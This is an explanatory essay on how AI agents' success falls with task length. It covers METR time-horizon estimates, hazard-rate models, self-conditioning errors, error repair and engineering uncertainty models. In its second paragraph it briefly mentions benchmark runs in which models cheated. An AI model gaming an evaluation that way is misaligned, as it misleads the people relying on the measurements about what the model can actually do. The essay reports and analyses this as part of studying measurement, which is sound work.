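Most of METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment, a limited resource or the chance of an irreversible mistake. The average score was 3.2 and none exceeded 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. With each extra point, success fell about 8 percentage points further below what the task's length predicted. Three more points would therefore reduce the chance of success from one in two to about one in four. The researchers chose the factors partly because they expected models to struggle with them, so the effect may be somewhat exaggerated. Models improved at about the same pace on messier and tidier tasks.

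How long a task takes a human also depends on who does it. When METR compared outside contractors with the people who maintained its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. The language models' success rates roughly matched those predicted from the contractors' times, but were worse than those predicted from the maintainers' times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined another weakness, which is that METR counts only successful human attempts. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although their doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A horizon can also depend on how runs in which a model cheated are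 treated.

Long horizons are especially hard to measure because a reliable estimate needs many tasks near the boundary. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR had moved to a revised suite in January, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on that suite. The new estimates mostly fell within the earlier margins of error. But by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even on the revised suite. Adding longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars.

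In November 2026, METR extended its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to coverage in The Information cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The week is approximate, because the human times for the longest tasks are estimates. METR's new suite also includes tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did worse on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

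Results from inside companies look much less impressive. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's coding agents now complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. If each band is represented by its midpoint, a logistic curve through the two current figures has a slope of about 0.46 and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data of this kind to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real work.

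The gap may be smaller than it looks. If OpenAI counts the hours a task takes people who know the code, and METR counts the hours it takes outsiders, a factor of 5 to 18 would turn two hours into between 10 and 40. But that factor comes from only a handful of software problems, too few to establish that this explains the gap. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed the tasks they assign as the models improved. A separate trial supports Naam's view. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

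### Rating several demands at once

OpenAI's figures also vary widely by type of work. Its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. On a curve with a slope of 0.46, that difference is equivalent to more than five doublings of task length. The two types of task may also differ in length, but length alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

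Zhou and colleagues separate such differences with 18 scales. Each scale has a written rubric that describes levels of demand from 0 to "5 or above", with three example questions per level. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, meaning how unusual a question is, and volume, which is proportional to the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. METR's measure of difficulty therefore corresponds to volume alone. Zhou and colleagues keep volume separate because it can make a task harder without requiring any new skill. For example, ten simple additions, scored as correct only if every answer is right, are harder than one but demand the same level of quantitative reasoning.

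OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks against these rubrics. For a sample of the questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the levels that five people had agreed on. A model's ability on one scale is the level at which it succeeds 50 per cent of the time, according to a logistic curve fitted to the questions on which no other demand is higher. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, and its average accuracy on the questions used was 62 per cent. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would cut that average below 40 per cent but leave the ability at 4.3. Unlike average accuracy, ability is meant to describe the model regardless of how many hard questions the test includes.

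The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of 15 models to estimate the model's chance of answering a question correctly, using the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. The classifiers' average AUROC, weighted toward the more accurate models, was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of training, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. Calibration error rose across these three tests from 0.01 to 0.02 to 0.04. A language model trained to predict success from the question's text matched these classifiers on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks.

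These are good results for a forecast made before the model has seen the question, and users can inspect the reasons for it. But the scores combine easy and hard questions, so much of the 0.75 may come from telling easy questions from hard ones. On new benchmarks, AUROC also fell most for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in their data, including a shortage of very hard questions, and expect broader coverage to fix it, though they haven't yet shown that it does. Their questions also include few tasks in which a model has to act and respond to changing conditions, as the doughnut truck does.

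### Errors on easy tasks

Language models can fail even on tasks that people consider easy. A standard logistic curve does not capture this, because it approaches 100 per cent success as tasks become easier. On such a curve, a large enough margin between ability and difficulty would prevent almost all failures. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) tested three families of models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. Larger models, and those with more training to follow instructions, got more answers right, but there was no level of difficulty, as judged by people, at which users could rely on them to make no mistakes. These models also declined to answer less often, and many of the answers they gave instead were wrong.

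Later models do better on METR's shortest tasks, which take a person no more than 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues measured success rates of 40 per cent for GPT-2, 95 for GPT-3.5, 98 for GPT-4o and 100 for o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But there are only 66 such tasks, and a model with a perfect score could still fail about 4 per cent of similar ones. In a 2025 paper, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Joshua Vendrow and colleagues at MIT looked for rare failures by removing faulty and ambiguous questions from 15 benchmarks, so that a wrong answer would usually be the model's mistake. Leading models of the time still made mistakes on elementary word problems.

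Statisticians can allow for such errors by giving the curve a ceiling below 100 per cent. If the ceiling is 97 per cent, making tasks easier cannot raise the success rate to 99 per cent. For a user who needs high reliability, the ceiling can therefore matter more than the horizon or the slope.

Some errors look like failures on easy tasks only because the people judging the task have knowledge the model lacks. One of METR's own software problems called for simple comments in ten files, and three models from 2024 failed it in all 30 runs. It took the maintainers less than five minutes but a contractor 93 minutes, which suggests that much of the work was understanding unfamiliar code. Missing knowledge doesn't explain mistakes in elementary arithmetic, where the question contains everything the model needs.

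### The dispute over puzzles

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported a much sharper boundary in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave language models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds failed completely beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not prevent this failure.

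A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution. If success falls from 95 to 5 per cent over three discs, the slope is about 2 per doubling, several times steeper than METR's curves. The slope may be steeper because the puzzles are all of one kind, whereas METR's averages combine many kinds of task with different limits, which flattens the curve.

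Alex Lawsen replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the tests had caused much of the collapse. The tests required a full list of moves, which for large puzzles would exceed the models' output limits, and some outputs included a statement that the list was being cut short. In a few trials, Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the moves, and models succeeded with 15 discs. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible, because a boat that holds three cannot take six or more pairs across under the rules. Lawsen later acknowledged that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained errors, but he was right about the impossible puzzles.

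The output limit explains less. At about ten tokens (the units of text that models produce) per move, ten discs need roughly 10,000 tokens, which leaves most of a 64,000-token limit for reasoning. Only larger puzzles exceed that limit, such as one with 13 discs, which needs 82,000. Success at writing a program also does not prove that a model can carry out a thousand moves without a mistake. A follow-up study by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), had models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, which reduced the amount of output needed at once, but they still began to fail at around eight discs.

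The same study found that models could solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the researchers used only solvable versions. Yet in Apple's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a solvable three-pair crossing, which takes 11 moves, but almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen few examples of the river puzzle in training. If so, the crossing would rate higher on Zhou's atypicality scale even though its solution is shorter.

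## How errors accumulate over a long task

A larger Tower of Hanoi puzzle requires more moves but no new skill. Suppose an agent makes each move correctly with probability r, regardless of its earlier moves, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing H moves is then rᴴ. If it gets 99 per cent of its moves right, it completes ten moves without a mistake 90 per cent of the time, 100 moves 37 per cent of the time, and 1,000 moves about once in 23,000 attempts.

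Rearranged, the formula gives the number of steps an agent can complete at a success rate s as ln s/ln r, where r is its accuracy per step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use it to argue that small gains on short tests can mean large gains in the length of task an agent can complete. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, the agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent, 693. The length of task it can manage grows tenfold, although a test of single questions would show an improvement of less than one percentage point.

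The formula assumes that steps fail independently, the error rate stays constant, and the agent never repairs a mistake. All three assumptions are doubtful for real agents.

### A half-life for agents

Most tasks do not divide into equal steps, so *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord of Oxford University, measures a task by the minutes a person would need for it, as METR does. Ord assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. The probability of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far, is called the hazard in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last.

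If the hazard is constant, an agent's chance of success falls with task length along the same curve as radioactive decay. Its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon is therefore a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with an even chance of finishing one day's work has a one in four chance of finishing two days' work. Only the total time matters, so the chance of completing an hour's work is the same whether it is counted as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

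The half-life determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.322 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, this predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He thought his curve fitted METR's results roughly as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number per model instead of two, but he had not tested this formally.

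Later models fit a constant hazard less well. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both failed on short tasks more often than their half-lives implied. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. With a constant hazard, the model would have completed 94% of 27-minute tasks instead of 80%. For GPT-5, the predicted 80% horizon was 44 minutes and the measured one was 25 minutes.

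### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Ord withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He had been persuaded by an analysis in which Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard way to describe a hazard that changes over time. The chance of surviving to time t is

exp(−(t/s)ᵏ),

where s sets the time scale and k sets the direction of change. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for ageing animals. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so whatever has survived so far is safer from now on.

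Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with values that Ord describes as clustered around 0.6. For humans, k was about 0.37. If that reading is right, an agent that gets through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second, and a supervisor should watch the beginning most closely. Improvements in models lowered the hazard throughout a task but hardly changed k.

A falling hazard explains part of the gap for Opus 4.5. When k is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes would require a k of about 0.48. Ord expected the model to have a more human-like k for this reason, and was puzzled when the fit gave it a value similar to other agents'. He suspected noise, since there is little data on any one model.

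The choice of curve matters most to people who need high reliability. The Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead, but they diverge at the extremes. The length of task that agents can complete 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic. Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible, but he concludes that nobody knows what that length is for current agents.

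### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Ord had noted a problem with this kind of inference in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Some tasks may be harder than others of the same length. If so, averaging across them produces a curve that looks like a falling hazard, even when the hazard is constant within every task.

Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. Each kind has a constant hazard. The agent completes 74 per cent of 10-minute tasks, 47.4 per cent of 60-minute tasks and 46.5 per cent of 70-minute tasks. The last two figures are close because the agent already fails nearly all the hard 60-minute tasks, so making the tasks ten minutes longer causes it to fail only a few more of the easy ones. Reading these figures as the progress of a single task would wrongly suggest that the risk of failure falls as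 the agent works, from 26 per cent in the first ten minutes to 2 per cent between minutes 60 and 70. In this example the 80% horizon is about a sixth of the 50% horizon, within the range Kwa and colleagues measured for real models.

Zhao proved in November 2026 that this problem is general. If a logistic time-horizon curve has an 80% horizon no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce it exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. The figures for Opus 4.5 easily meet this condition. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two mixtures, because their curves are identical. Both kinds of mixture can also produce any Weibull curve with k at or below 1. If tasks differ in difficulty but share one value of k, a fitted k of 0.6 therefore shows only that the shared value is at least 0.6.

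If the 80% horizon were more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the logistic curve would rule out a constant or falling hazard within that model. But no logistic or Weibull curve, however well measured, can rule out a rising hazard. Zhao illustrated how such a fit can mislead by simulating tasks with a constant hazard and varied difficulty. A Weibull curve fitted to the results gave a k of 0.53, close to the values that had convinced Ord.

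### Running the same task twice

Separating these explanations requires information that the curve leaves out, such as whether an agent that fails a task would fail it again. METR's repeated runs provide this information. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60 per cent of the sets of runs would be unanimous (all successes or all failures) if a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human, and if runs were independent. The actual figure was 83 per cent.

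The difference suggests that failure often depends on the particular model and task rather than on chance. If a model has an even chance of success on every run of a task, eight independent runs will all succeed or all fail less than 1 per cent of the time. Task difficulty doesn't seem to explain all the agreement between runs. One of Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models gives every task its own difficulty and still includes a term for the correlation between one model's runs on the same task, because a model may do better or worse on a task than the task's difficulty would predict.

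How much retrying helps depends on whether an agent's failures are independent. If an agent has a 50 per cent chance of solving each task on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, three attempts produce at least one success 87.5 per cent of the time. If it always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, three attempts are no better than one.

Small mistakes can also make an agent fail every run of a task. An agent with 95 per cent accuracy per step completes a 100-step task only 0.6 per cent of the time, so eight runs would nearly always all fail, each perhaps at a different step. Agreement between runs shows that the task largely determines the result, but not whether the agent lacks one essential skill or makes too many small mistakes.

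Zhao uses the agreement to estimate how the hazard changes within a task. In his model, a run succeeds on a task of length t with probability exp(−Z(t/s)ᵏ), where Z measures how hard the task is for its length and k determines how the hazard changes. Two independent runs both succeed with the square of this probability, exp(−2Z(t/s)ᵏ), which is also the probability that one run would succeed if the task were 2^(1/k) times as long. Because this holds for every Z, it also holds for the share of successes across any mixture of easy and hard tasks. Zhao can therefore plot the share of tasks on which one run succeeds and the share on which both succeed against task length, and estimate k from the horizontal distance between the two curves.

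| Hazard within a task | k | Two successes are as hard as one success on a task this many times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.5 | 4 |
| Constant | 1 | 2 |
| Rising | 2 | 1.41 |
| Sharp limit, so the agent always or never succeeds | Extremely large | Almost 1 |

Zhao applied this test to the runs METR has published for its original and revised suites. No model's 95% interval pointed to a falling hazard, though Zhao cautions that this is a lack of evidence for a fall, not evidence against one. For the strongest models, the estimates mostly pointed to a rising hazard. With GPT-5 on the original suite, two successes were as hard as one success on a task 1.23 times as long, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.45. Zhao also cites an analysis of the same data by Merlet Echavarría, who compared single runs with sets of four. The task length at which all four runs succeeded half the time was 2.3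 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard would have made it four times shorter.

The test assumes that runs of the same task are independent. If shared infrastructure makes runs in the same batch succeed or fail together, the hazard can falsely appear to rise. Zhao repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches. On the original suite, the intervals for all five of the strongest models still indicated a rising hazard. On the revised suite, only five strong models had enough such pairs, and the intervals for three of them indicated a rising hazard. When he used all pairs but only the revised-suite tasks that people had been timed on, the intervals indicated a rising hazard for none of the ten models.

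The data cannot test several other assumptions. One is that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, and another is that how METR chose which tasks to rerun did not distort the sample. The finding on whether the hazard rises or falls also depends on the logistic curve being the right shape. Zhao's fitting procedure differs from METR's, and it gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 132 minutes on the original suite, less than half the official figure.

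Even if the evidence for a "rising hazard" holds up, the term could mean two things. One is that an agent becomes more likely to fail as it works through a task. The other is that a two-hour task is more than twice as hard as a one-hour task from the start, perhaps because it needs a more complicated design. METR never observed the same task at two lengths, so its data cannot distinguish these possibilities. Zhao suggests running agents repeatedly on the opening portions of longer tasks.

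### Models that repeat their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a task simple enough to continue for as long as they liked. They gave the models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models had all the facts and did not need to plan anything, so they only had to carry out the instructions.

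Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, answered without writing out any reasoning, it made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers when they did each task separately, but they struggled to keep the total up to date while doing both.

Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The decline therefore meant that models were making new mistakes more often.

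Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because it already contained mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced each model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, smaller models still did worse than at the start, which is an effect of length, while models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) were almost perfect. As the researchers inserted more errors, accuracy dropped in both large and small models.

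They call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because training teaches a language model to produce a likely continuation of the preceding text, and after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. If so, the rᴴ formula overestimates the success rate of these models, because r gets smaller after each mistake.

Reasoning models did not show the effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right result instead of continuing a pattern. Another possible reason is that the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the conversation, so the models worked out each turn from scratch. The strong models in Zhao's analysis include reasoning models such as o3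 and GPT-5, so this kind of self-conditioning may not be why their hazard appears to rise.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six. Among the 2025 reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 at 80 per cent accuracy and GPT-5 reached 2,176. These results support the researchers' view of the Apple puzzles, that models can know a correct procedure and still fail because they make mistakes carrying it out.

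The running total is an artificial task, so the researchers also looked for similar behaviour in annotated records of failed agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, which consists of questions for a general assistant, 33 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. These are rough estimates, because an agent that keeps repeating an unsuccessful search may be copying its own mistakes or may lack a better strategy.

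### A steep drop and a faulty projection

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on tasks of different lengths. Most of the models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small or old by the time of the study, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest agents of 2026. In the task most like an agent's work, the model had to follow a hidden chain of nodes. It had to inspect each node with a tool to find the next one, so it could not plan ahead.

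| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Mittal concludes that success follows rᴴ, which was the best of three candidate formulas in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The success rates in this table fall faster than that. Qwen2.5-72B completed eight steps 87 per cent of the time, so under this formula it should complete 16 steps 0.87² = 76 per cent of the time, but it did so only 13 per cent of the time. The sample was probably small, since every percentage in the full results is close to a multiple of one-fifteenth, and one smaller model's success rate rose from 7 per cent at four steps to 33 per cent at 16. However, a fall from 87 to 13 per cent is too large to be due to chance in a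 sample of that size.

In the longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third to 44 per cent in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising risk of error during a task. But the first error typically came about a third of the way through, and models rarely recovered from it. If the scoring counts every step after an unrepaired error as wrong, accuracy would fall like this even if new mistakes did not become more frequent. Sinha and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by scoring each addition separately.

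Mittal's projections for longer tasks do not follow from the formula. Using an average reliability of 0.61 per step, the paper projects a success rate of 42 per cent over eight steps and 24 per cent over 100, but 0.61⁸ is about 2 per cent and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is effectively zero. No single value of r fits both projections, since the first needs 0.90 and the second 0.986. The paper may have averaged separate projections for models and tasks with very different reliabilities. Such an average levels off because a few combinations of model and task hardly ever fail, like the easy tasks in Zhao's mixtures. The projections would then describe the collection of tests rather than any particular agent.

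The two studies also differ on whether it helps to shorten the record that a model works from. Sinha and colleagues found that models kept their running totals correct for longer when they were given only the most recent turns. Mittal found that success fell more steeply with a shortened record than with the full one. The difference may lie in what the models lost. Continuing an addition requires only the latest total, so dropping earlier turns removes old mistakes without removing anything the model needs. Mittal suggests that shortening the record took away earlier reasoning that the models still relied on.

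### What repair changes

The discussion so far has assumed that a single mistake ruins a task, but people often notice and fix their mistakes. Ord suggested in 2025 that this is one reason people do better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that took 90 minutes. At a constant hazard they would have completed 6 per cent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 per cent. Ord also pointed out that a mixture of more and less able people could produce the same pattern.

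Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1 per cent of its steps, and succeeds if no mistake remains at the end. The table compares four versions of this agent and shows how much repairing mistakes can matter.

| Agent | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never repairs a mistake | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| Checks each step and repairs 80% of mistakes at once | 98% | 82% | 14% |
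| Does the same, but its checks also spoil 1% of correct steps | 89% | 30% | under 0.01% |
| Has a 5% chance at each later step of finding and repairing a mistake | 92% | 83% | 83% |

Immediate checks reduce the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, so the agent can take about five times as many steps before its success rate falls to the same level. Its success rate still follows rᴴ, so it will fail on a long enough task. The agent in the last row is slower to notice its mistakes, taking 20 steps on average, but its success rate eventually stops falling. At each step it has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake if it is on course, and a 5 per cent chance of correcting the mistake if it is not, so in the long run it is on course 5/(1 + 5) = 83 per cent of the time. The example generously assumes that a mistake stays repairable and that the agent makes no others while one is outstanding.

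Checking can also do harm. The agent in the third row repairs as many mistakes as the one above it, but it does worse than an agent that never checks, because it also spoils some correct steps, and there are 99 of those for every mistake. Sinha and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told models to verify their previous total before each addition. Gemma models improved at first, but the extra text filled their working space sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

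Some evidence suggests that models have become better at responding to failure. Kwa and colleagues examined a sample of unsuccessful runs and found that GPT-4 had kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31, while OpenAI's later model o1 had done so in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. The samples are small, and o1's failures were on harder tasks because it had solved more of the easy ones.

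Some mistakes can't be undone. A delivery truck that takes a wrong road can turn round if it notices in time, but it can't recover cargo that thieves have already taken. If one step in every hundred allows a mistake of this kind, a task of 10,000 steps has 100 such steps. An agent that gets each of them right 99 per cent of the time will complete the task at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, of the time, however well it repairs its other mistakes.

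## How uncertainties about the environment combine

Even an agent that makes no mistakes can fail because conditions turn out worse than expected. Part of its uncertainty about conditions is due to chance and would remain however much the agent knew, such as which way the motorcycle gang will turn at the next junction. The rest is ignorance of things that are already settled, such as which road the gang is on now. Better sensors can reduce this ignorance, but not the uncertainty due to chance.

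Chance and ignorance of a fixed fact can give the same probability of failure on a single run. They differ over many runs, because chance varies between runs while the unknown fact stays the same. For example, a robot that is heavier than its software assumes will be heavier on every attempt. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a set of simulated tests for robots that learn by trial and error, includes both random noise and shifts in the robot's own dynamics.

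### Capacity against demand

Engineers often treat what a system can do and what a task requires as two uncertain quantities. Suppose the doughnut truck can see an obstacle from 80 metres away on average and needs 50 metres on average to stop. Its mean margin is 30 metres, and it fails whenever the stopping distance exceeds the sight distance. If the two distances vary independently and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), then

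P(failure) = Φ(−m/√(σ_C² + σ_D²)),

where m is the mean margin, σ_C and σ_D are the standard deviations of capacity and demand, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The variances (the squared standard deviations) add up because an error in either distance can use up the margin.

| Mean margin | Standard deviation of sight distance | Standard deviation of stopping distance | Chance of failure |
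|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 10 m | 10 m | 1.7% |
| 20 m | 10 m | 10 m | 7.9% |
| 10 m | 10 m | 10 m | 24% |
| 0 m | 10 m | 10 m | 50% |
| 30 m | 10 m | 20 m | 9.0% |

The first 10 metres of lost margin add 6 percentage points to the chance of failure, the next 10 add 16, and the last 10 add 26. Equal increases in difficulty therefore raise the chance of failure by larger amounts as the truck approaches its boundary. The total uncertainty determines how steeply that chance rises near the boundary. If both standard deviations were 2 metres, the truck would fail only 0.02 per cent of the time with a 10-metre margin, but still half the time with no margin.

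The last row of the table has the same average conditions as the first, but the stopping distance is twice as uncertain. That does slightly more harm than losing 10 metres of margin, and a supervisor who looked only at averages would miss it. Israelsen and colleagues draw on two engineering principles that match the two parts of the formula. Designers should use well-calibrated models of uncertainty and leave enough margin that the uncertainty matters little.

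The formula gives the same failure rate whether a quantity varies randomly or is fixed but unknown. Suppose the sight distance varies from run to run, but the stopping distance depends on a road surface that nobody has measured. The first run on a new road still has a 1.7 per cent chance of failure. If it fails, though, the road is probably slippery, and the next run on the same road has about a 16 per cent chance of failure. If both distances varied independently on every run, the chance of failure on the next run would still be 1.7 per cent. A supervisor should therefore treat one failure on an unfamiliar road as evidence about the road, even when the overall failure rate is low.

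### Disturbances that arrive together

Fog shortens the distance at which the truck can see, and the damp road that comes with it lengthens the distance the truck needs to stop. Capacity then tends to be low just when demand is high. For correlated quantities, the variance of the margin is

σ_C² + σ_D² − 2ρσ_Cσ_D,

where ρ is the correlation, from −1 to 1. With a mean margin of 30 metres and standard deviations of 10, a correlation of −0.5 raises the chance of failure from 1.7 to 4.2 per cent. A correlation of −1 raises it to 6.7 per cent.

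Correlation can also make failure less likely. If the truck slows down whenever it can't see far, its stopping distance shrinks along with its sight distance. A correlation of +0.5 between the two distances reduces the chance of failure to 0.13 per cent, even though each varies as much as before.

A single correlation can describe weather poorly, because fog is often either present or absent. Suppose the truck has its usual 1.7 per cent chance of failure on clear days, but fog removes the whole margin on one day in 20. It then fails on half its foggy runs and about 4 per cent of all runs. A correlation of −0.5 gives nearly the same average, but here the failures are concentrated on a few days. If foggy days fall at random, about one in five month-long trials would have no fog, and the testers would conclude that the truck was safer than it is.

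Sensors that respond differently to the same disturbance reduce this danger. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Some of the models receive images from both a fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist. When the experimenters blacked out only the fixed camera, three of these models still completed between 43 and 67 per cent of their tasks. With both cameras blacked out, success fell to nearly zero. Changes in lighting mostly affected the fixed camera's view, so the success rates of models that used only that camera fell much more.

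### How uncertainty grows

An agent that moves without checking its position becomes less certain of where it is. Let P(t) be the variance of its position error after t steps. If each step multiplies the existing error by a and adds a new, independent error with variance q, then

P(t+1) = a²P(t) + q.

When a is below 1, the system partly corrects its errors. When a is 1, it keeps them, as a truck does if it estimates its position by counting wheel turns. When a is above 1, it enlarges them, as happens when someone reverses a trailer without correcting the steering. The table gives the standard deviation of the error, in metres, for an agent that starts with no error and has q = 1.

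| a | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 1.1 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 99 |

After five steps the three systems are hard to tell apart, so a short test is a poor predictor of a long run. If the truck has to be within 5 metres of its target after 20 steps, it misses 3 per cent of the time with a = 0.9, 26 per cent with a = 1, and 73 per cent with a = 1.1.

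Observations reduce the accumulated uncertainty. If the standard deviation of the truck's estimated position has reached 4.5 metres and the truck takes an independent position reading with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the best combination of the two has a standard deviation of 1.8 metres. The Kalman filter, a standard method in navigation, alternates between the calculation for movement and the one for measurement.

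The equation for P assumes that each new error is independent, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But a misaligned compass produces an error in the same direction every time. With a = 1, a constant error of 1 metre per step puts the truck 20 metres off after 20 steps, whereas independent errors of the same typical size put it about 4.5 metres off.

### Errors in the agent's world model

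To plan several steps ahead, an agent uses each prediction from its world model (for the doughnut truck, the transition model) as the starting point for the next. Suppose a quantity stays constant in reality but the model predicts it will grow by 2 per cent per step. The model looks accurate when tested one step at a time, yet its prediction is 49 per cent too high after 20 steps and 169 per cent after 50.

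The model's estimate of its own uncertainty can also be wrong. If the model uses a value of 1 for a when the true value is 1.1, it predicts a 26 per cent chance of missing the 5-metre target, but the true chance is 73 per cent.

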